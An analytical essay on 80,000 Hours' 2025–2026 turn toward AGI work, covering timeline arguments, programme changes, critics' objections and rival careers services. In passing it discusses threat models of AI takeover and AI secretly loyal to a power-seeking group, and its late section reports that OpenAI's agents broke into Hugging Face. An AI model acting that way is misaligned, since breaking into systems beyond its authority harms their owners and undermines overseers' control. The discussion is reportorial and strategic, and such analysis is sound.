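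Arden, who works on the 80,000 Hours website, replied that the risks were high enough that people didn't need fanatical views to put them first, though they might need to care somewhat about people who don't exist yet. Chana Messinger, who had recently joined 80,000 Hours from CEA, agreed that pluralism had a lot to offer but wanted organizations to act on what they believed. She accepted that the decision could be a mistake.

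The two sides were not far apart. zdgroff worked on AI full-time, was mostly persuaded of longtermism and agreed that AI risk was probably the most pressing problem. He called Arden's argument reasonable and said he disagreed, "but not strongly". He worried that the case for ranking AI first might depend on fanaticism, and he thought this was plausible enough that an organization that had started out as a general one should not put nearly everything into AI. This is an argument for worldview diversification, and someone could accept it while still putting AI first.

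Other commenters thought the philosophy was irrelevant, because people don't need longtermism to want to avoid being killed by AI along with everyone else. But effective altruists compare causes, and reducing a terrible threat isn't necessarily the best use of the next dollar. One commenter estimated that a campaign to pause AI might cost a few billion dollars a year, or roughly $1 for each year of healthy life it saved. Divided among eight billion people, the cost is somewhat less than that, but only if AI would otherwise certainly kill everyone and the money would certainly buy everyone an extra year. If each of those had a 10% chance, a year of life would cost a hundred times as much, or around $50. GiveWell's average of $4,500 per life comes to about $75 a year for a child who lives another sixty years, so the two costs would be close.

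GiveWell's figure of $4,500 per life also gives a rough test that doesn't depend on a pause. At that rate, $1 billion saves about 220,000 people, or 0.003% of everyone alive. Counting only people alive today, $1 billion spent on AI risk would do as much good if it cut the chance of AI killing everyone by about 0.003 percentage points. The real threshold is somewhat higher, because GiveWell's grants mostly save young children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person. Nobody has measured how much $1 billion reduces the chance of extinction, but someone with no interest in distant generations could find a reduction of that size believable. People who dislike long odds could still object that the money would have only about a 1 in 36,000 chance of making the difference, though that is far higher than the probabilities philosophers usually have in mind when they discuss fanaticism.

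Funding AI is much harder to justify over animal welfare than over malaria. The commenter who defended the Shrimp Welfare Project estimated that its past work had been 64,300 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities. On that estimate, $1 billion spent on shrimp would do more good than saving every living person, which many people would take as a reason to reject the estimate. But even if the true figure were a hundredth of that, $1 billion spent on AI would have to cut the risk of extinction by nearly two percentage points to do as much good as the same amount spent on shrimp. A funder choosing between AI and malaria probably doesn't need to count future generations to put AI first, but someone who gives animals substantial moral weight probably has to count them, or the effect of AI on future animals.

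Shorter timelines have made the case for working on AI less dependent on longtermism. If AGI arrives within ten years, nearly everyone it might kill is alive now, whereas many of them would not yet have been born if it were fifty years away. But when 80,000 Hours changed its strategy, it still described its goal as doing the most good for others "over the long term". It therefore had more reason to prefer AI than a funder focused on the present did, and people who shared its timelines but not its long-term focus could reasonably choose differently.

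### Do people have more influence if AGI comes early?

Someone who gives AGI by 2030 only a 30% chance might still plan mainly for that possibility if their work would matter more in that case than in the others. Writers on timelines call this "leverage", and several people have recently tried to estimate it. This reason to hurry is different from the fear that slow work will be too late.

*Timelines to what?*, in Coefficient Giving's newsletter Multiplier, works through whether to take a master's degree in public policy. Trevor Levin, who works on AI policy at Coefficient Giving, imagined a student who would spend 2027 and 2028 on the degree and then be 40% more effective until the end of 2036. If transformative AI arrived at the end of 2033, the student would have seven years of work without the degree, or five years with it that were equivalent to seven (5 × 1.4 = 7). When Levin considered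 several possible arrival periods instead of one date, the degree came out slightly ahead.

He then argued that when people make the important decisions about AI matters more than when AI reaches some level of ability. He used rough figures from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher with fairly short timelines, who gave full automation of AI research a 50% chance by March 2031. Even so, Greenblatt placed only 15% of the importance of all these decisions before 2029, with 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. On those figures, the student who takes the degree gives up the 15% and gains 40% of the next 45%, which is 18%, so taking the degree is the better choice. The figures also weaken the claim about a closing window, since someone who expects AGI soon can still think that most of the important decisions will come after 2032.

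Levin's last step was to allow for leverage, by assuming that a person's work would matter three times as much before 2029 as in 2029–2036, and a third as much after 2036. This raised the share for the years before 2029 from 15% to 44% and made the degree a much worse choice. He took the multipliers from a 2024 survey of Coefficient Giving staff that had asked a slightly different question, and he said they were quite possibly "totally wrong". The result is very sensitive to them. With Greenblatt's figures, the degree is the better choice if leverage is equal, but the worse one if work before 2029 matters more than 1.2 times as much as work in the following eight years.

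The arguments for a large multiplier are mostly Greenblatt's. If AGI comes soon, few other people will have had time to work on the problem, so each person's contribution counts for more. People working now can also target their work better, because they probably know which companies will build the first very powerful systems, what techniques they will use and which politicians will be in charge. Ord points out that all of these could change by 2035. One reader of Ord's essay, *Broad Timelines*, added that work aimed at an early AGI usually remains useful if AGI comes late, whereas work aimed at a late AGI is less useful if it comes early. Another reader was sceptical because AI companies had used the possibility of early AGI to justify pushing the technology forward.

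Mia Taylor and William MacAskill examined the question more fully in *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough note for Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. They compared three dates for the full automation of AI research (the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045) and asked how much a person could achieve in each case, leaving aside how likely each one was. They mainly argued that preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. Each estimated how good that future would be by multiplying several probabilities, including the chance of avoiding extreme concentration of power and the chance that people with good enough values would have influence.

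Taylor and MacAskill both found that the future looked best if automation came in 2035, 29% better than in the 2027 case by Taylor's figures and 54% better by MacAskill's. In the 2027 case, AI would probably improve so suddenly that a small group could seize power. A later date would give institutions more time to prepare, but by 2045 China would be about as likely as the United States to lead, and both thought extreme concentration of power more likely under Chinese leadership. Before doing the calculation, they had expected the future to look better the later AGI came. They warned that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could have put 2027 ahead.

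By these estimates, people trying to prevent a takeover should concentrate on the 2027 case if they could reduce the risk by at least 30–50% more there than in the 2035 case. Taylor and MacAskill thought that experienced researchers and policymakers who could start at once might well meet that threshold, but that funders probably would not, because donors would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in so short a time. With ten years, funders could build up organizations, train people and perhaps pay for large numbers of human-controlled AI researchers. People trying to improve the future in other ways, such as by preventing coups, should probably focus on even later dates, because humanity would then be more likely to avoid a takeover and have a future to improve.

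By this reasoning, there is a stronger case for moving experienced staff quickly than for spending money quickly. Coefficient Giving can choose between spending now and building up organizations that will be able to use much more money in 2035, but an expert who is working on AI gains little by waiting. By October 2026, the 2027 scenario was little more than a year away, so even its supporters could do little to prepare for it by recruiting newcomers.

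Ord doubts that the AI safety community needs more encouragement to hurry. He thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for AGI arriving early, but that people already working on AI risk prepare for it heavily and may even be betting on it. He would like them to do more work that takes five years or longer, such as founding research fields and training promising students. One reader replied that the community was not well prepared for early AGI, because it did too little to slow AI down and its research on problems other than alignment assumed there would be time to use the results. Levin, who favours giving early dates extra weight, wasn't sure the field's current balance was far wrong.

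Taylor and MacAskill judged outreach to school and university students much less valuable if AI research becomes fully automated in 2027 than if that happens in 2035 or 2045. 80,000 Hours had built much of its reputation with students and recent graduates, who may need years before they can do important work. If its leaders took short timelines seriously, they had a reason to change whom they advised as well as which problem they recommended.

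## What 80,000 Hours changed in 2025 and 2026

On 20 March 2025, 80,000 Hours announced a new strategy on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. It would put its "proactive effort" into helping people work on the transition to a world with AGI, and keep its existing articles online. It gave three reasons for the change, which were that AGI might arrive by 2030, that there was a chance to influence it before laws and norms settled, and that the charity could bring more people into the field in time (80,000 Hours, 2025).

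AI had topped the charity's ranking of problems since 2016. The announcement did not change that ranking, but all the programmes would now share one priority. Chana Messinger commented on the 80,000 Hours post that the charity had been talking about the change for more than a year. Some of its decisions from before March 2025 were therefore probably part of the same shift.

The charity set itself four goals for 2025:

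- Develop deeper views about the biggest risks of advanced AI and how to reduce them.
- Explain to the public why the risks matter and how people can help, through articles, the podcast and videos.
- Connect people with useful jobs through more headhunting, direct approaches to promising candidates and the job board.
- Build a faster internal culture, with more automation and more staff, above all staff who produce articles and episodes.

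Staff would choose work by asking "How much does this work help make AI go better?" Whether the work was about AI mattered less. An article on pandemics could qualify, for example, because AI may make it easier to design a pathogen. 80,000 Hours admitted that the test left many judgement calls. It did not know how much of its general career advice would pass, or whether to interview someone on another subject who would bring in a large audience. It had also just updated its material on mirror bacteria, hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image molecules, and was unsure whether such updates would still be worth the time if they had no direct link to AI.

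80,000 Hours said it would do little or no research on careers outside AI, and it told readers to assume that it would publish no new articles unrelated to AGI for the foreseeable future. It would also do less to build the EA community. Old articles and podcast episodes would stay up but be featured less prominently, and the job board would still list roles outside AI, but with a higher bar. The charity acknowledged that other causes would become more neglected as a result. It suggested that someone start a careers service for biosecurity and nuclear security, and it pointed readers to two smaller careers charities, Animal Advocacy Careers and Probably Good. It also said that not everyone who wants to do the most good should work on AI.

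Some readers asked why the charity had not kept the old 80,000 Hours as it was and launched a separate organization for AI. Cody Fenwick, a staff member, replied that they had considered a separate website and might still build one. But he said they would still have had to decide what to do with their existing staff, connections and website, and he thought the site did not convey how urgent they believed AI to be.

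80,000 Hours called the strategy a bet and said it would have a "reasonably high threshold" for changing it. It planned to work out which signs would show the bet was failing, such as news about the likely course of AI or evidence that its own work was having little effect. It did not name a date or a probability that would make it reconsider. In early 2026 it pushed back its AGI forecast but kept the strategy.

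### Articles and the list of problems

The decision changed the website more than the job board, because writing about factory farming takes time a writer could spend on AI, while listing a job in global health hardly gets in the way of finding one in AI safety.

The website had 6.6 million visits in 2024, and people spent about 157,000 hours reading it. After the announcement, the web team added a section on AI that included Todd's case for AGI by 2030, and substantially updated its article on AI systems that seek power. It published profiles of three other dangers: power grabs by people who control AI, catastrophic misuse of AI, and "gradual disempowerment", in which humanity slowly loses influence as AI takes over more of its work and decisions. Late in 2025 the team hired three writer-researchers and a content associate.

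Visits to the site fell in 2025. According to 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026), the main cause was a cut in marketing, so the fall is not good evidence that readers disliked the new subject matter.

In June 2025, 80,000 Hours revised its list of the world's most pressing problems and placed AI-enabled power grabs near the top. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* explained that the charity's profile of AI risk had mostly concerned AI systems with goals of their own, and that other dangers had since become apparent. The worry is that a company, government or army could use AI to gain extraordinary power and perhaps keep it. They might even do so unnoticed, by training a system that appears to serve the public but is secretly loyal to them. Because so few people work on this problem, 80,000 Hours thought it might be even more important for people to consider than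 AI takeover, though it also thought the problem might prove less pressing than it looked.

The charity removed three entries from the list: building effective altruism, improving how institutions make decisions, and research on global priorities. These are ways of getting better at solving other problems, and it had always struggled to rank them against those problems. It kept the articles online. It also merged nuclear weapons into great power conflict and combined its separate categories into a single ranking. The new AI profiles clearly came from the new strategy. The charity said it made the other changes for clarity and simplicity, and it could have made them in any year.

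In November 2026 80,000 Hours listed seven core problems on its site: loss of control over AI, extreme concentration of power, engineered pandemics, great power conflict, factory farming, global health and climate change. Five of these would be serious problems even without AI. But apart from notices about the charity itself, the sixteen newest articles, essays and interviews that month were all about AI. The problem list is therefore a poor guide to how the staff spend their time, and a reader interested in factory farming would find a profile of it but little new material.

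### The podcast and the videos

Most of the 2025 figures come from a review that 80,000 Hours published that September. The charity called it a minimal version and warned that it was more positive than a fuller one would have been, partly because difficulties are harder to write about clearly.

The podcast had to change more than most programmes because it had always covered a wide range of subjects. In 2024 it released 45 interviews, and people spent about 375,000 hours on them. By late 2025 the team expected about 80% of its episodes to be on AI for the foreseeable future, according to 80,000 Hours' *Changes to the 80k podcast*. Besides helping listeners choose careers, the team wanted to inform people already in positions of influence who would have to make decisions about AI without a background in it.

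Michelle Hutchinson moved from running the advising team to running the podcast, so that Rob Wiblin could concentrate on hosting. Part of the case for expanding the podcast came from a 2023 Open Philanthropy survey of people interested in work on global catastrophic risks. Of those who said 80,000 Hours had significantly influenced them, 45% said the podcast was an important part of that influence. By August 2026 the show had four hosts and the team had renamed itself the studio.

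The podcast's audience grew quickly in 2025. Monthly listening and viewing time beat the previous record by 43% in March and by another 59% in June, when the show was on course for 560,000 hours over the year. Video probably explains more of this growth than AI does. The team had switched to a video-first approach in late 2024, before the announcement, and YouTube's share of time spent on the show rose from 20% in 2024 to 64% in June 2025. Time on audio platforms such as Spotify had stayed mostly flat from 2023 to 2024. The charity also suspected that YouTube viewers were less engaged than its other listeners. A member of the team wrote in late 2025 that they had started to worry that the show was too narrow and repetitive, though they did not expect to return to the old mix.

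80,000 Hours had also decided to make documentary-style videos before it announced the strategy. It started a video programme in mid-2024, after its marketing team's films about pressing problems did well, and hired Messinger to run it from February 2025. Her team launched a YouTube channel about AI, *AI in Context*, on 9 July 2025, with Aric Floyd as host. The first film, a 34-minute account of the *AI 2027* scenario, had nearly two million views within a week and 5.1 million by the September review. Koehler (2026) reported more than ten million the following May. Another film, about xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", had more than three million.

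These are by far the largest audience figures in the charity's record. By the time of the review, people had spent more than twice as many hours on its content in 2025 as in all of 2024, mainly because of the videos. If everyone who started the *AI 2027* film had finished it, its 5.1 million views would have come to 2.9 million hours, five times the charity's total for 2024, so most viewers probably left early. The video team hoped to cause career changes, raise the standing of ideas about AI risk and get people to act, but in September 2025 it had not yet chosen its measures of success. Views are a reasonable measure of how many people heard about the risks, but a poor measure of how many changed jobs.

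### The job board and the advisers

The job board published 5,498 vacancies in 2024 and recorded about 960,000 clicks on them. After the announcement, Conor Barnes, who runs it, began to make jobs related to AGI more prominent. He added tags to highlight important roles and tried ranking vacancies by relevance as well as date. He also rebuilt the page of recommended employers, which had shown the best organizations in each problem area, around those with promising openings for AGI work, including some in biosecurity. The board still lists jobs in global health, climate change and animal welfare, but staff spend less time looking for them and rely more on outside evaluators. The charity accepted that it might miss less established employers as a result.

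80,000 Hours then surveyed 91 organizations and learned of about 181 new placements through its job board. At the 45 that gave usable answers, about a fifth of top candidates came from the board. Employers' median satisfaction stayed at 8 out of 10, although the board was sending more weak applicants than in 2024. The increase from the 142 placements counted for 2024 may not reflect a real improvement, because such surveys pick up jobs found in earlier years and the charity thinks its counts may be as much as three times too low. The total also covers every cause, so it doesn't measure how many people the new emphasis moved into AI.

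At the end of 2025 the job board missed its target for clicks because the team had turned to building a portal where users get job recommendations and track their applications. Automation and a better design had earlier more than halved the staff time the board needed over two years, while clicks doubled, but those gains had little to do with the new strategy.

The advisers had favoured people interested in AI for some time, so their work changed less. In 2024 they held about one call for every seven applications, and people rated the calls 6.03 out of 7 for usefulness. In 2025 the team raised its bar for accepting applicants, partly because of a shortage of advisers, which the charity called its main obstacle to growth. The higher bar cut the number of calls by about 20%. The team also began to offer calls to people who could contribute to AI safety soon, without waiting for them to apply.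 For the first three months of 2026 its four advisers planned roughly 300 calls, a rate of about 1,200 a year, which is a tenth fewer than in 2024.

Software now does some of what the advisers used to do. Late in 2025, 80,000 Hours tested AdvisorBot, an AI system that helps people prepare for a call with an adviser, explore jobs and get advice without a call. A year later, 80,000 Hours was offering a free AI career adviser to anyone visiting its site. People the advisers turn down can therefore still get some advice, but not the other help a human adviser offers, such as introductions to people in the field.

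### Headhunting

Headhunting shows the effect of shorter timelines more clearly than any other programme. 80,000 Hours revived it in 2023, partly because AGI might arrive early, after pausing it when early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective. Its headhunters send employers lists of suitable candidates but don't pitch the job or assess the candidates. They work mainly for organizations in AI safety and governance, and for some in biosecurity and field-building that support the same aim.

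80,000 Hours ran 129 candidate searches for employers in 2024, each of which took a person two to five hours. In late April 2025 it launched an automated version. An employer fills in a form, a language model picks candidates from the charity's database, and a member of staff checks the list before sending it, which can take as little as five minutes. The team ran 100 searches between April and June, more than twice its previous quarterly record of 47. 80,000 Hours presents this as a result of its new strategy, and one of the strategy's goals was to use automation to work faster. But the product came out only five weeks after the charity announced the strategy, so the team must have started building it before then.

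It was harder to tell whether the automated lists were as good. Across all 491 searches since 2023, the charity knew of 24 placements on which its work had some effect, or about one for every twenty searches, though some recent searches had not had time to lead to a job. By the end of 2025 the team had moved its effort from fully automated searches to searches that a person runs with help from AI, because it thought a few excellent lists for the best organizations were more useful than many good ones. It also expected that what it learned would improve the automated tool. In the last quarter of that year it scaled back its searches to hire a specialist, and still found 647 people whom employers hadn't known about and later contacted.

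The combined approach seems to have worked better. In *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles across our headhunting*, De Santis (2026) reported 187 searches for 79 organizations in the latest quarter. Employers contacted about three times as many of the recommended candidates as in a typical quarter. The service had helped place more than 40 people since the start of 2025. These figures come from the charity's own job advertisement, and it is hard to know which of the people placed would have got their jobs anyway.

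The programme's main constraint has also changed. In mid-2025 the team could produce 10 to 20 lists a week but didn't have enough worthwhile jobs to fill. By August 2026 it had more than 16,000 people in its database, but about half of the people employers eventually hired had never been in it, so the charity advertised for someone to find more candidates.

### Marketing, staff and money

80,000 Hours' biggest cut of 2025, to its marketing budget, had little to do with AGI. Over two and a half years, it had spent $4.8 million on social media advertisements and YouTube sponsorships. The results had mostly met or exceeded its expectations, but an analysis in the second quarter of 2025 suggested that the advertisements were not attracting its most promising users as cheaply as it wanted. It reduced the budget from about $3 million a year to about $1 million and turned to unpaid ways of reaching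 people, starting with video. It continued to give away free books. Because of the new strategy, the marketing team also began to test material for people whose main interest was AI.

The charity had already grown a great deal before it changed its strategy.

| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and contractors (full-time equivalent) | 24.1 | 34.0 | 36.8 |
| Cost | $6.66 million | $9.09 million | $10.38 million |
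| Hours people spent on its content | 446,000 | 531,000 | 579,000 |

Between 2022 and 2024, costs rose by 56% and hours of attention by 30%, so the cost per hour rose from $15 to about $18. The videos will have reduced that figure sharply in 2025, but an hour spent watching a YouTube video probably changes fewer careers than an hour spent reading the career guide.

80,000 Hours had 35 people in the summer of 2025. By early 2026 it had 50 primary staff: 15 in operations, 12 in career services (advising, headhunting and the job board), seven on the podcast, six on the website, four on video, three in marketing and three in the chief executive's office. This count is not directly comparable with the figures in the table, which include contractors and a share of the staff of its former parent charity. About 20 people joined in the first half of 2026, some of whom were already included in the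 50. In October 2026 the charity said it had nearly doubled in size since mid-2025, which suggests 60 to 70 staff.

The new strategy explains part of this growth. Increasing capacity was one of the charity's goals for 2025, and an organization that expects AGI soon has a reason to hire now. In May 2026 80,000 Hours advertised eight roles at once, with full-time salaries from $90,000 to $253,000, and said a shortage of staff was one of its biggest bottlenecks. When a reader asked why it had taken so long to reach 50 people, a staff member answered that the charity had been too committed to hiring slowly with a high bar, that several changes of chief executive had made hiring difficult, and that recruitment took a lot of senior people's time. The charity now thinks it was probably a mistake not to grow sooner.

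Those obstacles were unrelated to AI, and the charity might well have grown faster after 2024 under its old strategy. 80,000 Hours also needed some of its new operations staff because it had become independent in April 2025 and had to run its own finance, personnel and governance systems.

A few of the newcomers came from the movement's general organizations. Messinger had worked at CEA. So had the person who ran the EA Forum, who left to build software for the career services team (*Moving on from the EA Forum*, 2026).

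### The book and the strategy of 2026

In 2024, 80,000 Hours agreed to publish a new edition of its career guide with Penguin Random House. When it announced its AGI strategy, it decided to go ahead with the book because the text was nearly ready and would bring its ideas to more people. The publication date was late May 2026. Todd wrote the new edition, *80,000 Hours: How to Have a Fulfilling Career that Does Good*, with help from the web team. It has two new chapters on AI, one about its effects on the job market and one about why it is the most pressing problem. The rest is still a guide for anyone who wants a satisfying career that helps others.

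That month 80,000 Hours (2026) also published *Our strategy at 80,000 Hours*, a fuller statement of its aims. 80,000 Hours now says it focuses on "existential-scale issues" from advanced AI, meaning threats to humanity's survival or its control over its own future. Its examples are misaligned AI that seeks power, extreme concentration of power and biological threats that AI makes worse. It considers these the most pressing problems "by a considerable margin". Its mission still doesn't mention AI, and it calls itself cause-neutral, meaning it would change its priorities if it stopped believing that AI was the most pressing problem.

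A charity that has hired dozens of people to work on AI will find it harder to reach that conclusion than one whose staff work on many problems. In May, 80,000 Hours' top cultural values included a "fast, innovative, AI-focused internal culture". By November it had replaced them with a list that doesn't mention AI: long-term impact, team mentality, prioritisation and urgency, good judgement, and proactive ownership.

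In the new statement, 80,000 Hours gives a much later date than in its 2025 announcement, writing that AI able to do most economically valuable intellectual work will probably exist by 2040, "and potentially much sooner". It chose a conservative date so that the page would not become outdated, and warns readers not to take it as its current forecast. But it evidently thinks its strategy would make sense even if AGI took another fourteen years, because the stakes are high, only a few thousand people work on the problem, and laws and institutions for AI are still taking shape.

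80,000 Hours still wants to reach students. Its target audience is talented, altruistic English speakers, mostly aged 18 to 45, and its website is mainly for the younger of them. The charity thinks younger people are more willing to change careers but older people can often contribute sooner, so its advisers, headhunters, and podcast and video makers try to reach the whole age range. Arden Koehler, who leads the web programme, said in March 2025 that the charity hoped its new urgency would appeal to older people. She accepted that its audience might shrink overall, but thought it could still do more good because careers differ so much in their impact. In its strategy, the charity also counts AI models as part of its audience if they serve the people it wants to reach.

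By late 2026 the charity was trying to influence AI companies more directly. After OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face that summer, 80,000 Hours published a series of videos and essays in response to growing public concern. In one, Wiblin asked everyone who worked at an AI company to reconsider whether their job was still the best way to help. In another he recommended careers in investigating the companies and campaigning against their mistakes. Luisa Rodriguez, one of the podcast's hosts, compared ways to slow AI development, including a complete pause. In October the charity advertised for its first senior in-house lawyer, partly because it did not know how much policy-related work a British charity could take on.

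## Objections to the 80,000 Hours decision

The announcement drew dozens of comments on the EA Forum. Many of the critics already took the risks from AI seriously, and some worked on them full-time. Apart from the dispute over whether ranking AI first requires longtermism, they mostly argued about what a careers charity with a general name and a large audience should do for people who care about other causes. Staff, including the chief executive, Niel Bowerman, replied to many of the critics.

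### How much had really changed

Some readers thought 80,000 Hours had only written down what it had been doing for years. One preferred the blunt announcement because it let young people make up their own minds. Staff made a milder version of this point. Arden Koehler wrote under the announcement that the charity had long given more priority to threats to humanity's survival than the movement as a whole did, and Cody Fenwick added that it had told its readers for many years that AI came first.

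Before the announcement, organizers of the University of Chicago's EA group had noticed that 80,000 Hours' advisers leaned toward AI, and felt uncomfortable sending students to them.

The decision was a real change for the podcast. Luisa Rodriguez told a worried listener that only about 12 of the 38 episodes on the main feed in 2024 had focused on AI, far below the share the team now planned. The listener had argued that an episode with Meghan Barrett on insects seemed to have drawn many people to that subject, and that they would probably not have worked on AI otherwise. If so, dropping these episodes hurts other causes a lot and gains AI only the staff time. The listener suggested letting other groups make episodes for the channel, so that 80,000 Hours could spend its own time on AI. Rodriguez accepted that the harms were major and said she was sad about them, but she did not take up the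 suggestion. 80,000 Hours also decided to stop writing new articles on other causes, which was just as real a change.

### A separate name for the AI work

The most popular alternative among the critics was to launch the AI work under a new name and leave the old 80,000 Hours in place. A commenter called Rocky pointed out that the charity had spent thirteen years building its advice, its search rankings and people's trust, and that smaller projects could not replace these quickly. She would have settled for a lean version of the old service.

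Fenwick replied that a new website would not settle how the charity should use the staff and site it already had. When Håkon Harnes, another commenter, suggested a separate brand, Koehler said the team was still considering a second site but was leaning toward changing the existing one. It was not considering a new organization, because setting one up would take a lot of work and the matter felt urgent. Another reader added that a new site would need years to build an audience.

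The point about audiences is weakened by the success of the charity's *AI in Context* video channel, which drew millions of views under a new name. A video channel is easier to launch than an advice service, but the charity evidently didn't need its old name to find an audience for its work on AI. Fenwick's point about staff is stronger. A second name would not have added staff, so every writer who stayed with the old service would have been one fewer writing about AI. Rocky's lean version would still have needed some of the charity's 37 or so staff, though perhaps only a few, and nobody from 80,000 Hours estimated how many.

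Another commenter argued that 80,000 Hours should stay as it was, because the movement needs one careers charity that covers every cause and 80,000 Hours was the best placed to be it. A reader answered that the movement also needs a strong careers charity for AI, and that 80,000 Hours was the best placed to be that too, so the choice should depend on which gap somebody else could fill sooner. A third commenter thought 80,000 Hours had no special duty to serve everyone, because careers advice is not a natural monopoly in the way that the EA Forum or a university's EA group is. Others can set up a rival service, and two already had.

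Some readers cared more about how the site would look to strangers. Romain, who had managed the French translation of the career guide, discovered effective altruism while searching for ways to do good in his career. He wrote that he would have skipped a site about AI, though AI later received the largest share of his donations. He wanted the charity to put its effort into AI without changing its branding. Another commenter wanted the branding changed so that nobody would assume the charity was taking care of global health careers.

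80,000 Hours promised to test different ways of presenting its new focus and kept its general branding, so it still attracts people like Romain. They now find little new material on anything except AI. The main issue for people who run student groups was whether this is a good introduction or a misleading one.

### Students and newcomers

Noah, an organizer at the University of Chicago, said his group asked everyone who finished its introductory course to apply for a call with an 80,000 Hours adviser. He expected the group to stop doing this and did not know where to send people instead. A former organizer from the same university called the change a net loss for student groups. He valued the application itself because it made students think through their plans, and the chance of a call gave them a reason to complete it.

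80,000 Hours turned down most applicants, so most of those students would never have got a call. That limits the loss, but it doesn't help a first-year student who has not yet chosen a cause.

Chana Messinger, of the 80,000 Hours staff, hoped the new arrangement would at least be clearer, since people could now choose whether to hear the case for AI. Nick Laing, one of the most persistent critics, replied that it would feel like "a bit of a bait and switch" to send someone to advisers whose advice could lead only one way. Another person thought the charity had given a false impression of openness before and was now being honest. Both views could be right, since a student who knows about the focus loses nothing by applying, but an organizer still needs to find a neutral adviser.

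Staff suggested that groups offer students a choice of advisers, encourage them to attend conferences, and keep using the career guide with a warning about its priorities. This reassured one organizer. Her group already required one-to-one conversations, using a worksheet adapted from the charity's, and took most of the career readings in its introductory programme from the guide. A passer-by at the group's stall had come across the guide in a course whose professor had no connection with effective altruism. But the organizer was counting on the guide staying the same, and the 2026 edition has a new chapter on the case for AI as the most pressing problem.

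The critics also worried that fewer people would join the movement. zdgroff cited survey results in which about 30% of effective altruists said they would not have got involved if the movement had not focused on their top cause, and for most of them that cause was not a threat to humanity's survival. Messinger agreed that the charity would lose some newcomers and called this "definitely a hit", but thought it was worth taking. She also thought AI had become so familiar that it might not put many people off. Bowerman replied to Laing that the charity's purpose was to help solve the world's most pressing problems, not to bring people into effective altruism.

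Laing answered that it did so anyway, and the surveys support him. Bowerman's reply justifies the charity's choice by its own aims but doesn't reduce the loss to everyone else. The size of that loss is still unclear. A summary on Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that engagement with CEA's programmes grew by 20–25% in 2025 after two years of decline, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden collapse in interest. But CEA was trying to grow that year, and many of the people at its 2025 events must have first read 80,000 Hours years earlier, so a loss of newcomers would take time to appear.

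One reader thought they might be decent at AI safety work but had ruled it out because they were sure it would ruin their nerves. They asked where the charity would send people like them. A staff member said it had no written guidance on this, and gave it as one reason for not recommending AI work to everyone.

### Whether other advisers filled the gap

80,000 Hours had pointed people who wanted other kinds of advice to two smaller charities, Probably Good and Animal Advocacy Careers. Conor Barnes, who runs the 80,000 Hours job board, said the three organizations' job boards roughly divided the work, with his covering existential risk, Probably Good's leaning toward global health, and Animal Advocacy Careers' covering animals. Another organization, High Impact Professionals, helps experienced people move into work that does more good.

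All three alternatives are active, though by their own accounts they work on very different scales.

| Organization | Whom it serves | Advice given | Career moves it reports | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably Good | People interested in any cause | More than 500 calls | More than 85 | About 18 months to May 2026 |
| Animal Advocacy Careers | People who want to help animals | More than 100 coaching sessions | 26 | 2024 |
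| High Impact Professionals | Mid-career and senior professionals | Mainly a six-week course | More than 50 | 2025 |

Probably Good is the closest substitute, because it advises people who have not chosen a cause. In *We grew ~10x last year, and are now planning for the next*, Probably Good (2026) reported 17 times as many career moves as in its previous evaluation period, which implies only about five in that earlier period. It hired two advisers and rebuilt its advising programme almost from scratch. Clicks on its job board rose to more than 150,000 a year, and its newsletter reached 13,000 subscribers. It also tried headhunting and workshops, then paused both so that its advisers could concentrate on calls.

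Probably Good is still much smaller than 80,000 Hours. It holds the equivalent of a little over 300 calls a year, about a quarter of what 80,000 Hours held in 2024, and its job board gets about a sixth of the clicks that the 80,000 Hours board got that year. But 80,000 Hours cut its calls by only about 20% in 2025, or roughly 260 a year if the comparison is with 2024, so Probably Good may have added more calls than 80,000 Hours removed. Nobody has published how many of the calls 80,000 Hours still holds are useful to people who don't want to work on AI.

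Probably Good attributes its growth to a grant from Coefficient Giving. According to Good Ventures' *Probably Good — General Support (2024)* (2024), the grant was for $2 million and was made in September 2024, six months before 80,000 Hours announced its change, so the growth was not a response to the announcement. Animal Advocacy Careers also received a grant before the announcement. According to Longterm Wiki's *Animal Advocacy Careers — General Support (2025)* (2025), Open Philanthropy gave it $1.5 million in February 2025 to cover three years, or about $500,000 a year. By comparison, Animal Advocacy Careers reports that it filled 105 jobs in its first five years at a cost of around $950,000. It planned to hire another adviser and hold 240 coaching sessions in 2025, more than twice as many as the year before.

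High Impact Professionals doesn't solve the Chicago organizers' problem, because it works with people who already have careers. Its course seems to suit them. High Impact Professionals counts 79 of the 359 participants in the first seven rounds, or 22%, as having moved into high-impact careers. In autumn 2026 it was hiring for four jobs and adding a track for people who want to found organizations.

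All these figures come from the organizations themselves, and it is hard to tell which people would have changed jobs without help. Probably Good asks its users how likely they were to make the change anyway, but admits that its method is still "very much a work in progress". Coefficient Giving, the organizations' main funder, reports in *Going Bigger* that the careers groups it supports exceeded expectations on career changes and other measures. It says it has made 28 grants meant to help people change careers, 13 of them not tied to any cause, but that most of the money went to fellowships and structured placements. These programs help people who already know roughly what they want to do, while advice matters more to people who don't.

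The critics were right that nothing could immediately replace the old 80,000 Hours, but somewhat too pessimistic about what would exist a year later. A student group can now send an undecided member to Probably Good and expect a reasonable service, though one with less reach than the old 80,000 Hours. None of the three alternatives specializes in biosecurity or nuclear security, a gap 80,000 Hours had invited others to fill.

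### The tone of the announcement and the lack of warning

Laing was more upset by the way the charity announced the decision than by its reasons. He found the post upbeat and insensitive, with almost no recognition that it might hurt people who had given their careers to global health or animals. Its section on what the change meant for other causes did not mention that people working on them might feel abandoned, or that fewer newcomers might join the movement. He was sure the staff had discussed all this, which made the omission stranger. Other readers disagreed, and one found the tone clear and sober.

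The staff accepted nearly all of the critics' complaints about tone. Bowerman apologized, said he wished he had done more to reduce the hurt, and noted that he had come into effective altruism through global health himself. Koehler said she had reviewed the post mainly to make it clear and short, and wished she had also made it show more of the thought behind the decision. The charity had no dedicated communications staff. Barnes wrote a comment expressing sympathy for the friends and organizations that felt left behind, and Laing thought the post would have been far better if it had opened with that. Laing also thanked Bowerman for replying in person.

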